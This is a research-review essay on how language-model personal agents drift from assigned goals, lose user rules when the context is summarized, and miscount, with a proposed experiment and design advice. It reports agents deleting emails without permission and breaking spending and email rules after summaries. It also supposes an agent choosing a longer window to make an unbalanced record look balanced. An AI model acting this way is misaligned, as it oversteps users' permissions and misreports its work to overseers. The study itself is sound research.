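Most of the methods described so far assume an agent that stores numbers and applies a rule to them. Most personal agents that companies now offer run on language models, which choose each action by reading a text called the context, made up of the user's instructions, the agent's earlier actions and their results. Unless the developer adds a separate tally, the service record is whatever the context contains about past evenings, and the rule for balancing the user's values is a sentence near the beginning.

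### Sticking to a goal

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to depart from its assigned goal over time. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it by having language models manage a simulated stock portfolio. The instructions set one goal, either maximizing profits or minimizing emissions, while the agent received emails and news stories favoring the other. In a harder version, the agent first had to pursue the other goal for a while and then return to its own. All four models, which date from 2024, drifted to some extent, and they drifted more after spending longer on the other goal. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, still bought the right stocks after 64 steps on the other goal, which took up more than 90,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

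The models drifted more by failing to act than by acting. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, bought the right new stocks after a detour but kept more of the wrong old ones after longer detours. A personal agent could make the same mistake if it booked new evenings with friends as asked but left in place the standing work sessions it had set up during a busy month.

Copying seems to cause much of the drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the detour with meaningless text of the same length, most models drifted much less. When they replaced the agent's past replies with random strings, drift grew with the number of such replies. They consider this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

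Newer models resist the pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) found almost no drift over 30 steps in GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and others. But when these models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, many continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 was consistently resilient. In another test, when the assigned goal changed partway through a run, the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, but Qwen3-235B and Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning carried on with the old goal.

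A user can easily create either situation by switching to a better model that inherits the old one's history or by asking for more time with friends after three months of mostly work.

These tests have only one correct goal at any time, so they don't measure balance. They suggest, however, that an agent's history affects how well it can alternate. An agent that continues the pattern WWWW neglects health and friends, while one that continues WHFWHF serves all three values. Switching often between values might therefore be easier for a language model to keep up than spending long blocks on each, though neither study tested this.

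### A pull toward some values

How far an agent drifts also depends on which value is under pressure. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a written rule that favored one value over another, such as efficiency over security, and code containing comments in favor of the other value. They ran each condition ten times, with 12 programming requests per run. Some conditions used the opposite rule, and some had no comments.

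By the ninth request, GPT-5 mini was breaking the rule every time when the rule favored efficiency and the comments favored security. It showed no comparable drift when the values were reversed. Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely broke a rule without pressure, but it broke rules when comments appealed to privacy, or when they appealed to security and the rule favored convenience. Grok Code Fast 1 instead drifted away from privacy.

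Violations tended to increase over a run, particularly under pressure. But the agents also read more of the comments as the context grew, so it is hard to separate the effect of a longer context from the effect of repeated persuasion.

Saebo and colleagues tested only values related to safety. If a model leans toward health over work in a similar way, health could gradually get more than its third even when the user asks for equal shares. The user would probably notice only from the tallies, because each evening of exercise looks reasonable on its own.

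### Keeping two quantities in balance

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) contains the tests closest to balancing values. It ran Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini for 10 trials of 100 steps on each of several simple tasks. In one, the model had to keep two independent quantities near their targets while random changes pushed them away. In another, it divided a limited amount at each step between two goals with diminishing returns, so spreading the amount scored higher than concentrating it. For example, if each goal scored ln(*x* + 1) for an amount *x*, giving ten units to one goal would score 2.4 and giving five to each would score 3.6.

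The models often started well but then began to maximize one quantity, even when it had a target they should not exceed. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta about the same tests, adds that one model consumed more of such a quantity at every step. Sometimes a model stopped correcting the other quantity. An explicit hint to balance the two goals with diminishing returns helped a good deal but didn't prevent every failure. Both models could keep a single quantity near its target, so the difficulty came from having two to manage.

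Running out of context space can't explain these failures, because the context was far from full. Pihlakas and colleagues suggest that the models may copy their own recent actions, which would fit the stock-trading results, or that training may favor maximizing a plain sum. The paper says the models fail reliably, while the post mentions that some trials succeeded to the end. Both models are old and small by current standards. Newer models may well balance goals better, but their success in the stock-trading tests doesn't show that they do.

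The models neglected one of the two goals even though they received the current quantities and their reward after every step.

### Rules that disappear from summaries

An agent that works for months will exceed the maximum length of its context many times. When that happens, the software around the model usually has a model summarize the context, and the agent continues from the summary. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) calls this software the harness.

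In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but to wait for permission before deleting any. The agent obeyed in all 100 sessions until the harness summarized the context, then deleted emails without permission in 30 of them. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested seven models on nine rules, such as a spending limit and a ban on emailing people outside the company. The models broke no rules while the full context was available, but broke them in 30% of cases after a summary.

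In both studies, the outcome depended mainly on whether the summary included the rule. The second row below covers 81 of Chen's cases, which three models classified by majority vote.

| | Violations if the rule survived | Violations if the summary lost it |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 2 of 25 (8%) | 28 of 75 (37%) |
| Chen | 0 of 18 (0%) | 25 of 63 (40%) |

Chen also had models act on each other's summaries. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of cases when it used its own summary and in 53% when it used one written by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A user who switched to a more careful model might therefore gain little if the harness kept using the old model to write summaries.

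Summaries raised violations by only 6 percentage points for rules that models tend to follow anyway, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, but by 50 points for rules specific to one organization. "See friends at least once a week" is like a company's spending limit, because if a summary omits it, the model has no other reason to follow it.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports similar losses in more capable models on long programming tasks. The task had three rules against cheating, and the summary prompt included an explicit instruction to record constraints that should persist. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. However, more frequent summaries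 hardly affected the task scores of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, partly because the agents could reread their own files. A user who looked only at the finished work might therefore not notice that the summaries had left out a rule.

They also examined 269 instructions from real sessions with coding agents. The next summary lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. "Book dinner with Sam on Friday" is like an instruction about what to build, and the dinner will be in the calendar even if the summary omits it. "Don't let work take more than four evenings a week" is an instruction about how to work, and it may not be recorded anywhere else.

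Estimates of the overall loss vary widely. Summaries kept 81% of the instructions in these real sessions. In tests by Wang and colleagues, they kept only 17% of the instructions that the researchers inserted into long conversations, and at most 29% of those that occurred naturally in coding tasks. Those tests mostly used smaller models to write the summaries, which may explain part of the difference.

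### Losing count

Even if the agent retains the rule, it has to know how many evenings each value has received. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, process 400 records and write a running count after each one. It made no counting errors in 20 runs. When Serval inserted irrelevant text before each record, it miscounted in all 20. Relevant text, such as a list of the record codes seen so far, had the same effect.

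Errors also persisted. When Serval secretly added 10 to the count in one of the model's past replies, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. If a similar error recorded 14 evenings with friends instead of 4, a text-based agent might put off the user's next evening with them for weeks. But when Serval inserted the correct count before each new record, the model returned to the correct count within two steps in every run.

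Larger models make other kinds of counting errors. *Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could find a given number of distinct items, between 10 and 100, in software projects. The agents often submitted the same item again or stopped too early. The table shows how often one agent design succeeded on 36 tasks with each of three controllers, programs that supervise the model.

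| Controller | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Carries out the model's actions | 3% | 31% |
| Also refuses to let it stop early | 8% | 47% |
| Also tracks submissions and searches, and removes repeats | 72% | 69% |

With the tally, the weaker model did as well as the stronger one, and far better than the stronger one did without the tally. General-purpose memory systems also reached 72% with GPT-5.4, but no more than 6% with GPT-4.1 mini. Two commercial coding agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex CLI with GPT-5.4, solved many tasks with 50 items but only three of nine with 100. Adding a checklist to the prompt didn't help.

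### What an external tally changes

A developer can keep the service record outside the model's context, in a small file that a program updates after each evening. The file would hold the user's rules, the length of the window and the tally for each value, and the program would insert them before the model plans anything. Summaries then can't delete the rules, and a miscount by the model doesn't carry over to the next evening. Chen brought violations back to zero by reinserting the rules after every summary, which took about 47 tokens. Wang and colleagues stored users' constraints separately and retained over 90% of them.

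The tally still has to be accurate. Cai and colleagues' controller relies on a program that checks every submitted item, but a personal agent has no such program for an evening with friends.

The *BioBlue* results also show that a model may not act on a correct tally even when it is shown one. In the email experiment, the agent still made unauthorized deletions in 13 of 100 sessions when the rule was repeated after the summary. The most successful controller in the table displayed the count but also removed repeats and blocked early stopping. A personal agent could likewise block plans that would fall below a floor.

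### The missing measurement

None of these experiments measures how evenly an agent serves one user's values by day, week or month. Researchers could fill this gap by having an agent plan twelve weeks of evenings for a simulated user who values work, health and friends equally. A separate program would record which plans took place. The researchers could then vary four things:

| What varies | What it would show |
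|---|---|
| The user asks for balance each week, each month or without naming a period | Whether the agent adapts its plan to the window |
| Which of the three activities offers the best opportunities | Whether the model leans toward a particular value |
| The agent has its full history, a summary or an external tally | How much of the imbalance comes from lost information |
| The first month is balanced or all work | Whether the agent copies its past |

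For each run, researchers could report the longest time the agent went without acting on each value. They could also report the shortest window length at which Jain's fairness index averages above 0.95, the threshold Koksal and colleagues used for wireless networks. That length would be the period over which the agent balances the values in practice, regardless of its instructions.

An agent that chooses at random leaves out a value in about 17% of weeks. Researchers would need about 100 simulated weeks per condition, or nine runs of twelve weeks, to distinguish it from an agent that leaves one out in 5% of weeks. They would need more if the weeks within a run resembled each other.

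### Who sets the window

Developers' published specifications affect who may decide how an agent balances goals. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* ranks instructions from the platform (OpenAI itself) above the developer's, and the developer's above the user's. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) separates fixed rules from defaults that users or developers can override. OpenAI also wants its models to try to understand the user's goals and give critical feedback, without steering the user toward an agenda. An agent could follow this by pointing out that a fifth evening of work conflicts with the user's wish to see friends. But these principles don't specify whether it should speak up after three days or three weeks.

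If the developer sets the window, every user starts with the same one, however different their lives are. The developer may also set it by accident. If a harness summarizes at 100,000 tokens and the agent uses 20,000 a day, a tally that exists only as text could be lost every five days, or sooner when the agent is busier. If the developer resets the tally with every new conversation, the window lasts only as long as that conversation.

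The user knows best which delays matter, but their answer may depend on how the agent phrases the question, as the concert budgets showed. The user's choice is also more easily lost than the developer's default. Chen found that summaries didn't increase violations when a rule was in the system message, which contains the developer's standing instructions and which harnesses often preserve. When the same rule came from the user, summaries increased violations by 50 percentage points. So if the developer's default is one month and the user asks for one week, the agent may go back to one month after the next summary without anyone deciding that it should.

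An agent that sets its own window could adapt it to each value and to changes in the user's life. But if it also reports on its own performance, it can make an unbalanced plan such as log A look balanced by choosing a longer window. The agent might also infer the wrong window from the user's behavior, or influence the user to accept a window that suits its plan.

It is probably safest if the developer sets a visible default window, the user can change it, and a program stores the chosen window with the tallies. The agent could suggest a different window but would need permission to adopt it. When suggesting one, it should show the tallies under both windows so that the user can see whether the longer one merely hides eight evenings without friends.
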